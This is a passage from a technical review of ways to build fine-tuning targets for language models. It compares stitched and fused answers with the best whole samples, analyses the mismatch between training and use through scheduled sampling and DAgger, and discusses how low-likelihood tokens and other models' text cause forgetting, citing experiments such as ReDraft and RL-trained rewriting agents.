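Fusing answers requires no explicit segments, groups or scores, which is convenient but leaves no record of why a passage was kept. The order of the candidates can also affect the result. Khairi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and still found that the first two in the prompt contributed slightly more text than the rest.

### Why stitching should help

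Suppose an answer has $K$ segments, each good with probability $p$, and a developer draws $N$ samples. The chance that at least one whole sample is good throughout is

$$P_{\text{whole}} = 1-(1-p^K)^N$$

and the chance that every segment of a stitched answer is good is

$$P_{\text{stitched}} = \big(1-(1-p)^N\big)^K$$

Suppose a developer draws four samples of a three-segment answer, and each segment is independently good half the time. All three segments are good in one sample out of eight on average, so the chance that at least one of the four samples is good throughout is $1-(7/8)^4 = 0.41$. A stitched answer needs only one good version of each segment among the four samples, and the chance of having that is $(15/16)^3 = 0.82$. A developer who kept whole samples would have to draw thirteen to reach the same 0.82.

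The gap grows quickly with length. With ten segments, at least one of four whole samples is perfect about 0.4% of the time, while the stitched answer is perfect 52% of the time. Matching that rate would take about 760 whole samples.

These figures assume that segments succeed or fail independently, both within an answer and between answers. If the segments of an answer are always all good or all bad, at even odds, whole samples and stitched answers both succeed 94% of the time, so stitching gains nothing. Stitching also gains nothing if every sample makes the same mistake, because there is no better sentence to borrow. Errors do seem to vary between samples, at least in descriptions of images. *POPEN* (2025), which describes a system that outlines objects in pictures, reports that invented details usually appear in different places in different responses, and the system combines several responses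 for this reason.

The figures also assume a perfect scorer. If the scorer judges each segment correctly only nine times in ten, and the software picks at random among the accepted segments, the chance of a fully good stitched answer falls from 0.82 to 0.61. If the same scorer chooses the whole sample with the most accepted segments, the chance of a fully good answer falls only from 0.41 to 0.34. Stitching still does better, but it loses more because each segment is another opportunity to pick wrongly. With ten segments, the chance of a fully good stitched answer would be only 0.2.

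Finally, the arithmetic assumes that a segment that is good in its own answer stays good in any other. This is the most doubtful assumption, and drawing more samples or scoring single segments more accurately will not make it true.

### Two good plans that do not mix

Suppose someone asks a model how to get to the airport. Half of its answers begin "Take the train from Central Station" and continue "Get off at the third stop." The other half begin "Drive south on the ring road" and continue "Leave your car in the long-stay car park." All four sentences are correct. But if the software picks the opening and the continuation separately, half of the stitched answers mix the two routes, telling a driver to get off at the third stop or a train passenger to leave their car in the car park.

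Stitched answers with more segments are less likely to be consistent. With two plans of four segments each, there are sixteen equally likely combinations and only two follow one plan throughout, so one stitched answer in eight is consistent. With $K$ segments the share is $2^{1-K}$. Milder mismatches, such as the mix of casual and formal paragraphs in CH-Wang and colleagues' intermediate rewrites, can arise in the same way.

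A model trained on these answers learns that the opening does not predict the rest. After "Take the train", half of the targets continue with the third stop and half with the car park, so the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability of 0.5. Before training, it gave the matching one, the third stop, a probability near 1. If it learns the new probabilities fully, half of its own answers will be mismatched. Mixing in unstitched answers reduces this share in proportion, so if a fifth of the targets are stitched, a tenth of the best-fitting model's answers will be mismatched.

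Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found the same flaw in an older training method called scheduled sampling. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) had proposed the method because a model in ordinary training always predicts the next token after correct text, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. At each position, scheduled sampling randomly gives the model either the real previous token or one it has just sampled, and it uses sampled tokens more often as training proceeds. The target is the real next token in both cases.

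The trouble is that the real next token belongs with the real previous one. Huszár worked this out for sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q$ the model's, and $\epsilon$ the probability of keeping the real first symbol. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

$$D = D_{\text{first}} + \epsilon\,D_{\text{kept}} + (1-\epsilon)\,D_{\text{sampled}}$$

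Each term on the right is an average KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the ones it has to match. $D_{\text{first}}$ covers the first symbol. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is ordinary training on the second symbol, where $Q(x_2 \mid z)$ has to match $P(x_2 \mid z)$ after a real first symbol $z$. $D_{\text{sampled}}$ covers the cases where $z$ is the model's own sample. There $Q(x_2 \mid z)$ has to match $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of each second symbol, regardless of $z$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the best solution therefore approaches the product $P(x_1)P(x_2)$, in which the second symbol does not depend on the first. For $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the solution lies between this product and the true distribution. In the airport example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ would give the matching continuation a probability of 0.75.

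Joining separately chosen segments produces the same kind of training example, an opening followed by the continuation of a different opening. However, Huszár's result describes a model trained to the limit, and scheduled sampling had contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition. He speculates that its users stopped training before the flaw took full effect. His argument therefore shows which way mismatched targets push a model, but not how far they will push it in a normal training run.

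A developer can avoid the problem by choosing segments in order. The model writes four openings, the scorer picks one, and the model then writes four continuations of that opening. The model writes each continuation for the text before it, and the chance of a fully good answer is still 0.82 if each new segment is good half the time. This method is slower because each round has to wait for the last, and the developer can't reuse finished samples.

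### Training on shuffled and borrowed steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, measured how training on badly joined text affects a model. They started with 4,618 long reasoning traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview had solved mathematics problems correctly. Another model split the traces into steps, mostly at points where QwQ had backtracked or checked its work. The researchers then shuffled, deleted or replaced some of the steps, taking the replacements from other correct traces in the dataset. They left the written solution after each trace unchanged and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version with SFT.

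The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on the intact traces.

| Change to the steps | A third of steps | Two thirds | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling all the steps removed the benefit of training, and replacing all of them left the model 12 points worse than before training, even though every borrowed step came from a correct trace. False content did much less harm. Accuracy was still 63.1% after training only on traces that reached wrong answers, and 62.0% after training on traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random. It collapsed only when all the digits were random, falling to 2.7%.

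These results are a problem for stitching, which makes individual steps more accurate but may make them fit together less well. In this experiment, how well the steps fit together mattered far more than whether they were accurate. Accuracy probably matters more for factual answers. Qwen already knew the mathematics and was learning a way of working, with checks and second attempts, which it could learn even from a trace with a wrong result. A model learning facts about the Moon could learn a false claim from an inaccurate sentence.

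Much as the airport example predicts, the trained models wrote steps that were coherent individually but did not follow from one another. After training on borrowed steps, a model would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or suggest a different approach before it had tried any. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. This is probably because the splitting model often cut the original traces just before such words, so many steps began with them. Shuffling put a random step first, and the model learned to begin its answers the way a typical step begins.

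Normal stitching is less disruptive than this because it combines attempts at the same problem. The steps borrowed here often came from a different area of mathematics, so a counting argument might appear in the middle of a geometry proof. The column for a third of the steps is probably a better guide, and it shows a loss of 2.6 to 4.0 points. Even that is uncertain, because two of the four benchmarks are small. One problem on AIME 2024 changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 points.

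### Reading stitched steps instead of imitating them

*Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (Miles, Toker and colleagues, 2026) combines steps from several attempts at the same problem. It does this at test time, while answering a question, and does not train a model on the result. A diffusion language model writes the attempts. It fills in many masked positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so it can produce varied attempts quickly. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, then rates every sentence. The method keeps the sentences that score above a threshold, adds the whole best-scoring attempt, and sorts everything by its original position. A conventional language model reads this list and works out the answer. It is told to choose a consistent subset if the steps conflict.

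With four attempts per problem, this gave 54.2% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 49.2% when the final model was given only the best whole attempt, and 52.0% when it was given only the sentences above the threshold. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the corresponding figures were 91.5%, 90.1% and 90.4%. As expected from the arithmetic, stitching helped more on the harder problems, where a complete correct attempt is less common. It helped most when the list also contained one whole attempt.

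Shuffling the steps lowered accuracy on MATH500 only from 54.2% to 53.0%, whereas in Li and colleagues' results shuffling cancelled the whole benefit of training. A model that reads jumbled steps can reorder them and skip the contradictions, but training a model to imitate those steps teaches it to write jumbled solutions. Success with stitched text at test time is therefore weak evidence that the same text would make a good training target. A developer could instead train on the fresh solution that the final model writes, which would amount to fusion.

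The experiment does give useful figures for how well a scorer can pick steps. Miles and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label 2,016 steps from 60 problems as correct or incorrect. Of the steps their main scorer accepted, 89% were labeled correct, and it accepted 89% of the correct ones. For a smaller scorer, these figures were 83% and 78%. If errors are independent, ten accepted steps would all be correct about 31% of the time with the main scorer and 15% with the smaller one, so a high proportion of the training targets would be flawed.

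In some failures, the scorer rejected a step the solution needed. In others, it gave a high score to a fluent but wrong step near the end, which led the final model to the wrong answer. Sometimes all the attempts shared an early error, so there was nothing correct to select. When the stitched list contained at least one wrongly accepted step, the final model still reached the right answer in 8 of 26 cases.

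Miles and colleagues conclude that incomplete exploration causes most failures and isolated scoring mistakes matter less. They took 50 wrong answers, added one missing step to each list and ran the final model again. One failure came from a correct step that the scorer had rejected, seven came from a step that no attempt contained, and two came from the stitching or the final model. Adding one step could not repair the other 40. But this test only adds steps, so it can't detect a failure caused by a wrong step that the scorer accepted. The 18 unrecovered cases suggest that such failures are not rare.

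The process reward model rates a step after reading the steps before it in the same attempt, and the score does not change when the software moves the step into another answer. But "So $x$ must be 3" may be correct after one set of definitions and false after another. This is the airport problem again, and even a scorer that rated every step correctly in its original place would miss the error.

### Stitched descriptions against whole ones

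Few studies directly compare training on stitched answers with training on the best whole samples. A clean test would use the same samples and scorer for both and change nothing else. The closest comparison is by He and colleagues, although it used image descriptions and DPO. They built 8,000 preference pairs in several ways and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each set. The table shows how often the trained model's descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the picture (lower is better) and its accuracy on AMBER, a test with yes-or-no questions about images. Before training, the figures were 53.6% and 73.5%.

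| How the researchers built the pairs | Descriptions with invented objects (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching, full procedure | 5.9 | 82.1 |
| Stitching without the extra answers about each detail | 12.6 | 77.9 |
| Stitching with randomly chosen candidates | 29.7 | 78.9 |
| Stitching without smoothing | 35.5 | 80.1 |
| Best and worst whole samples, ranked by the scores of their statements | 9.7 | 80.9 |
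| Best and worst whole samples, ranked by one overall judgement | 25.5 | 73.5 |
| Preferred description rewritten by another model | 11.3 | 79.3 |

The full procedure beat the best whole samples by 5.9% to 9.7%, and He and colleagues credit the selective replacement of segments. The second row makes this doubtful. Given the same original samples as whole-sample ranking, and no extra answers about each detail, stitching did worse on both measures. The advantage seems to come largely from asking the model again about details such as the clock or the bridge. Stitching still deserves some credit because it can use those extra answers and whole-sample ranking can't. But the table does not support the claim that recombining a fixed set of samples beats choosing the best one.

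Scoring statements separately cut the rate of invented objects from 25.5% to 9.7% even when the researchers kept the samples whole. This was a larger improvement than stitching then added. A developer who worries about coherence could score statements separately and leave the answers intact.

Leaving out the smoothing rewrite had the largest effect. The same selected statements, put into the template without it, gave a rate of 35.5%, worse than randomly chosen statements with a rewrite. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by only two points, so the model could still recognise what was in a picture, and the damage appeared mainly when it wrote descriptions. This fits the idea that badly joined text harms a model's writing more than its knowledge, though a single training run can't rule out other causes. The rate also rose, from 5.9% to 13.4%, when the software matched statements by topic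 alone, without checking that they concerned the same part of the image.

Pairing the stitched description with one of the model's original descriptions as the rejected answer, instead of the deliberately poor one, barely changed the rate of invented objects (6.4%) but lowered AMBER accuracy to 76.8%.

Image descriptions are well suited to stitching. He and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the topics in a description are often only weakly related, so a sentence about a clock does little to constrain a sentence about a bridge. With 20,000 pairs, their procedure reduced the rate of invented objects to 4.0%, and scores on two tests of general ability rose. Parts of different proofs or travel plans can be mixed much less freely, because each part depends on the one before it.

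### Fused answers as training data

Khairi and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using SFT, between fused answers and the best single answers. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A, each answered the same 10,000 prompts, which the researchers had translated into nine languages. For one training set, a reward model picked the best of the five answers to each prompt. For the other, Command A fused the five into one. The researchers trained a 111-billion-parameter model on each set with identical settings. For the tests of geography and mathematics, they added training prompts from those subjects.

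| Test | Before training | Trained on best whole answers | Trained on fused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompts, win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | 22.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Translation, XCOMET-XL | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Geography questions, accuracy (%) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| School mathematics, accuracy (%) | 85.2 | about 90.4 | 89.2 |

Fused answers did slightly better on three of the four tests. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on good answers of either kind. The size of the advantage on the geography test is unclear, because the paper gives it as 1.8 points in one place and 1.0 in another.

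The advantage on open-ended prompts disappeared when GPT-4o compared the two trained models directly. It preferred the model trained on whole answers in nine of eleven languages, mostly by a few points. Khairi and colleagues describe the two as about equal, which seems fair, but it means the 2.5-point lead depends on using Gemini as the opponent. Training on fused answers gave a 7-billion-parameter model a gain of about half a point on translation and none on open-ended prompts. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the version trained on whole answers in every language. The researchers suspect that a small model needs different training settings.

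They suggest that fusion may not suit mathematics problems with a single correct answer, or that the fusing model lacks the specialised mathematical training that reward models usually get. They also note that the practice problems are popular and that both the student and Command A may already have seen them.

Fusing answers improved the training targets more than it improved the trained model. On the geography training questions, 58.6% of the fused answers were correct, compared with 49.8% of the best whole answers and 48.9% of the answers from the most accurate of the five models. This lead of almost nine points shrank to less than two when the trained model answered new questions. Some shrinkage is expected, since a model can learn a way of reasoning from correct answers but not facts about places the training questions never mention.

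The comparison also changes who judges the answers, because a reward model chose the whole answers and Command A wrote the fused ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from Command A being a better judge than the reward model, not from combining answers. Command A was not just replacing the candidates with its own knowledge, though. Working alone, it answered only 40.5% of the geography questions correctly, the lowest score of the five. In a separate check, string matching could almost always trace more than 80% of the text in fused answers to the candidates. The check has no stated minimum match length, so short coincidental matches may inflate that share.

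When Khairi and colleagues fused answers at test time, the size of the fusing model made a large difference. Gemma models with 4 billion parameters fused poorly, and moving from a model with 27 billion parameters to Command A, which has 111 billion, raised the win rate by another 5.5 points. Small models did better when they only scored the candidates. A developer without a strong model may therefore be better off choosing a whole answer than fusing several.

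Variety among the candidates also mattered. Khairi and colleagues measured the quality of the training answers themselves by their win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the candidates came from five different models, fused answers won 65.4% of the time and the best whole answers won 61.0%. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%. Fusion therefore gained almost nothing in the setup that is much closer to that of a developer who wants to improve a model with its own samples. The samples may have been too similar, since the researchers drew their training answers at a low temperature, which keeps a model close to its most likely wording. In a translation test with more varied sampling, Command A fused five of its own drafts. In German, Russian and Chinese, the result scored higher than the best draft, even when the researchers used a human reference translation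 to identify that draft. They did not train a model on these translations.

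## Imitating answers the model finds unlikely

An answer combined from several other models' answers, or a clinical note with a doctor's additions, can contain text that the model being trained would almost never write. During SFT, a few of these unlikely tokens can cause most of the change to the model. The model is also trained to continue someone else's text, although in use it has to continue its own.

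### How hard an unlikely token pushes

At each position the network gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the target token is $y$, the SFT loss at this position is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating it with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

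The last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token (a one-hot target). Training moves the logits against this gradient, so it pushes the target's logit up with strength $1-p_y$ and every other logit down with strength equal to that token's probability.

A target token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Suppose an edited answer has 200 tokens, and the model gives 190 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other ten a probability of 0.01. The 190 expected tokens contribute a total push of 1.9 and the ten unlikely ones contribute 9.9, so 5% of the tokens supply 84% of the push.

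The push can't exceed 1, so a one-in-a-million token pushes hardly more than a one-in-a-hundred token. But the push stays close to 1 until the model has largely learned the token, and repeated passes over the data keep applying it. The logit figures are only a rough guide to what happens inside the network, because all tokens share the same weights and their effects can add up or cancel out. A small push that recurs in every answer may matter more than a large one that occurs once.

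### Tokens that contradict a confident model

A model can give a token a probability of 0.01 because it strongly favours another token, say at 0.98, or because it finds a hundred tokens equally likely. Training on the 0.01 token gives its logit the same upward push, 0.99, in both cases. It also pushes the favourite's logit down by 0.98 in the first case, and each of the other 99 logits down by 0.01 in the second. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and is about 0.1 nats in the first case and 4.6 nats in the second.

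Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call target tokens with low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". In their example, the model strongly predicts "ball" as the next word, but the target is "truncated icosahedron". They found a prominent cluster of these tokens in solutions written by a larger model, but not in text the model had sampled itself.

They suspected that confident conflicts cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of existing abilities while a model learns something new. They tested this by ignoring the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. Forgetting on their benchmarks almost disappeared, and they concluded that these tokens are its main cause. That conclusion may be too strong, because dropping tokens that cause large updates also reduces how much training changes the model overall. A control that dropped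 equally unlikely tokens with high entropy would separate the two explanations.

Their full method keeps all tokens but multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy at that position, scaled between 0 and 1. They trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-235B. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: SFT | Maths: weighted SFT | General: before | General: SFT | General: weighted SFT |
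|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the best test because it had a lot to learn. Weighting kept nearly all of its gain in mathematics and removed about two thirds of the forgetting. The smallest model gained only about a point from either method, and most of its forgetting came from one Chinese language test, where SFT lowered its score by 10.7 points.

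Ignoring tokens completely can also remove useful training signal. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the mathematics score fell to 65.6, below both the 69.3 achieved with the weighted loss and the smallest model's score before training.

Corrections in edited answers often consist of confident conflicts, which are tokens the model finds unlikely because it confidently predicts something else. If the model confidently predicts that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, the weighted loss would nearly ignore the words that correct it, because entropy doesn't distinguish a necessary correction from a pointless change of vocabulary. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and can preserve confident mistakes.

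### Errors that grow with length

Robotics researchers studied the mismatch between training and use long before language models made it a common problem. If a program learns to drive by imitating a competent driver, its training examples show the road only from positions where such a driver keeps the car. Once the car drifts towards the verge, the program has no example of how to get back. A language model trained on edited answers has the same problem, and scheduled sampling was an attempt to solve it.

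Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much this can cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Each of $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total. Then plain imitation guarantees only

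$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of the length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a learner that makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong too. With an error rate $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand, a 200-token answer would then contain about 19 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not spread. Doubling the length to 400 tokens would nearly quadruple the average, to about 71.

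Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The learner first imitates the expert's own demonstrations.
2. The learner then acts by itself, and the software records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action it would take there.
4. The learner trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

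$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that a single policy can achieve on the situations collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with length. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and errors grow only in proportion to length. If one mistake ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The result also assumes that the expert can label any situation the learner reaches, and that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is not true of a neural network's loss.

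Editing a model's draft meets the first of these requirements only up to the first edit, because the model did not reach any later state by itself. Asking an expert to continue the model's flawed text would be closer to DAgger, if the expert can do it well. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found that large teacher models become unreliable when they work from a smaller student's text. The student was also much less confident than its teacher on the teacher's text, even after training on the teacher's solutions.

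The $T^2$ bound is based on counting wrong actions, whereas SFT minimises the logarithmic loss. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that quadratic growth is avoidable with this loss. The number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with task length if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the total reward grows with length and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the error grows only linearly, as it does for DAgger. The older worst cases involve learners that must learn each step separately, but a language model uses the same weights at every position. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Results for text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

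Edited answers may not meet the condition that the learner can represent the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this condition fails, next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows with the length of the answer. It also proves that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in general. The condition can fail when the expert sees information that the learner doesn't, as when a doctor adds a test result to a note. On this theory, the risk of compounding errors is greatest for edits that depend on outside knowledge and may be very small for edits the model could have made itself.

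### Off-policy training and forgetting

Two groups compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) to test whether forgetting comes from the SFT loss or from the text it trains on. In RL, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that RL learned new tasks with much less forgetting, mainly because it trains on the model's own text rather than because of other features such as a KL penalty. Training on text sampled from a slightly older version of the model, for example at the start of each pass over the data, also seemed to reduce forgetting.

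RL differs from SFT in two ways. It trains on the model's own text, and it also learns from bad answers by making them less likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested these differences separately by comparing methods with each combination of the two on science questions. Methods that used the model's own text forgot less, whether or not they also learned from bad answers. Forgetting also increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. This suggests that imitating text far from what the model would write changes the model more, and that the larger change disrupts more of what it had learned before.

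Nie's small experiment suggests that how far a model moves from the original does not fully explain how much its score falls. The harsh SFT run left the model with 83% of its original score on two unrelated tests. Nie then had this damaged model continue text that a student model had begun, and trained the student on the continuations. The student's writing drifted from the original model's almost exactly as far as the damaged model's had, but the student kept 95% of its score. However, Nie measured drift with simple word-based features, which may have missed other differences between the two models.

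### Revising the model's own attempt

If training on answers the model finds unlikely causes forgetting, a developer might have the model write the correction itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this, called ReDraft, in *Redraft, Don't Just Distill*. The model answers a question and keeps its answer if it is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model gets an expert's answer and revises its own attempt, keeping the parts that were right. A checker then discards revisions that are still wrong, and SFT uses the rest. During SFT, the model learns to produce the revised answer from the original question alone.

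They tested this with two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on counting objects, reading clocks and reassembling pictures cut into four pieces. GPT-5.5 wrote the expert answers. Perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$, so a perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens. The table averages gains and losses over all three tasks and both models.

| SFT target | Median perplexity for the 3B model | Gain on the new task (points) | Loss on eight older benchmarks (points) |
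|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | 5.33 | 52.9 | 16.6 |
| ReDraft | 1.62 | 56.9 | 1.5 |

The model's own wrong attempts had a median perplexity of 1.30, so its revisions stayed close to its usual writing. Training on the revisions taught the new tasks slightly better than training on the expert's answers, and caused about a tenth as much forgetting.

The average overstates the usual difference between SFT and ReDraft. Training on clocks and jigsaws, where the models started near zero, lowered scores on the older benchmarks by 7.8 points with SFT on expert answers and by 2.2 with ReDraft. SFT's overall average loss was 16.6 points, so it must have lost about 34 after training on counting, which the models could already do about half the time. ReDraft still did better on every task, but a developer teaching a completely new skill would probably see a smaller benefit than the average.

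ReDraft also depends on the model's ability to revise. The instructions in the main experiment stated the correct answer, so a model could copy it and adjust its reasoning to fit. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the expert's solution without separately stating the answer, the 3B model successfully revised only 0.6% of its failed clock readings and 2.5% of its failed jigsaws. For a 32B model, the figures were 99.5% and 96.8%.

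For the 3B model, they therefore asked GPT-5.5 to edit the draft and change only what was wrong, which is the closest match to an ordinary edited answer. The edits had a median perplexity of 3.29, compared with 8.16 for GPT-5.5's own answers to the same two tasks. Training on the edits gave 85.8% accuracy on clocks and 79.3% on jigsaws, compared with 76.4% and 72.5% for SFT on the expert's answers. The more likely targets reduced forgetting much less than they improved accuracy, and on clocks they hardly reduced it at all. The average on the older benchmarks was about 75.5 before training. After clock training it was 72.5 with the edits and 71.8 with the expert's answers, and after jigsaw training it was 75.0 and 72.9.

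### Training a model to rewrite the data

A developer who has a set of expert solutions can ask the model to put them into its own words. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* that the rewritten text may still be unlikely under the model during SFT. The model writes the text after reading the question, the expert's solution and an instruction to rewrite it, but during SFT it sees only the question.

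They trained a rewriting agent with RL to solve this problem. The agent is a copy of the model with a small set of extra trainable weights. For each mathematics problem, it writes ten versions of the expert's solution. A version gets no reward unless its final answer is correct and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts its reasoning. Among the versions that pass, the reward is higher for text with a low NLL given the question alone, and for text whose meaning differs from the other versions. Rewarding different meanings discourages the agent from writing every solution to the same template.

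The trained agent then rewrote 50,000 new solutions. Depending on the model, between 23% and 40% of the rewrites failed the check and were replaced in the training set by the expert's originals. The table compares average scores on mathematics and on general tests after SFT on three versions of the data.

| Model | Test | Before training | Expert solutions | Rewrites from a fixed prompt | Agent's rewrites |
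|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Maths | 12.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| | General | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| | General | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| | General | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 37.6 |

Training on the agent's rewrites improved mathematics about as much as training on the expert solutions and caused far less forgetting. Rewrites from a fixed prompt led to smaller gains in mathematics and more loss of general ability than the agent's. For Llama-3.2-3B, an agent trained on mathematics also worked on data from other subjects. On logic puzzles, training on its rewrites gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the originals (73.6% and 73.8%), while general scores fell by 4% instead of 19%.

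Removing the reward for likelihood gave the most informative result. With everything else in place, Llama-3.2-3B's general score after SFT fell from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below the result for fixed-prompt rewrites. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the effect. But an agent rewarded for likely text may also write shorter or simpler solutions, which could reduce forgetting whether or not they are likely. The method also takes a lot of compute. Training the 3B model's agent took 38 GPU-hours, compared with about six for the SFT run that used its output.

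### Are likely targets better?

Choosing the target the model finds most likely doesn't ensure that the target is correct. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on its own varied solutions before RL. When all of those solutions had wrong final answers, the model ended up worse on all six benchmarks than with RL alone.

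A model can learn more from wrong solutions that it finds likely than from correct ones that it finds unlikely. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17% and 19% after training on correct human solutions, and both scored 23% after training on solutions from a larger Gemma model. Solutions with wrong final answers also beat the human ones for Gemma-2-2B, probably because many of their steps were sound. The human solutions had a higher loss at the start of training, and paraphrasing them with a language model improved the results. Greater likelihood may not be the only reason, since a paraphrase may also spell out steps that a person skipped.

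Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on wrong solutions from the larger Gemma model raised the small models' accuracy from near zero to between 16% and 21%, while training on correct solutions from the same model raised it to between 34% and 38%.

*TraceForge* (2026) offers further evidence that familiar reasoning helps. Replacing the teacher's own reasoning trace with one in the style of the student's model family added 3.7 points on one programming benchmark and 7.1 on another. In a separate comparison with identical final answers, training on the method's own traces gave scores of about 60%, while training on another generator's traces gave 3.7% and 6.6%. Scores that low suggest the model had stopped producing usable programs, so this comparison is a poor measure of the effect of style alone.

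A model also learns little from a target it already expects. For a token at probability 0.99, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect on the counting task. Training the two models on their own correct answers raised accuracy by 1.0 and 1.3 points, compared with 12.8 and 11.4 points for ReDraft, which added corrected versions of the failures.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of likelihood as a guide to choosing training answers, in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had 11 teacher models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. For the student Qwen-2.5-7B, the best solutions were somewhat unfamiliar, but not extremely so. Among the six teachers shown in detail, Magistral-Small's solutions had the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL),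 at 0.55, and led to a score of 47.6. Qwen-3-8B's solutions had an NLL of 0.65 and led to 52.0, while GPT-OSS-20B's had an NLL of 1.36 and led to only 42.7.

Across all teachers, the rank correlation between average NLL and the student's final score had a mean strength of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Average solution length correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.53. Because teachers also differ in length, style and accuracy, the correlation with NLL can't show that likelihood caused the better scores.

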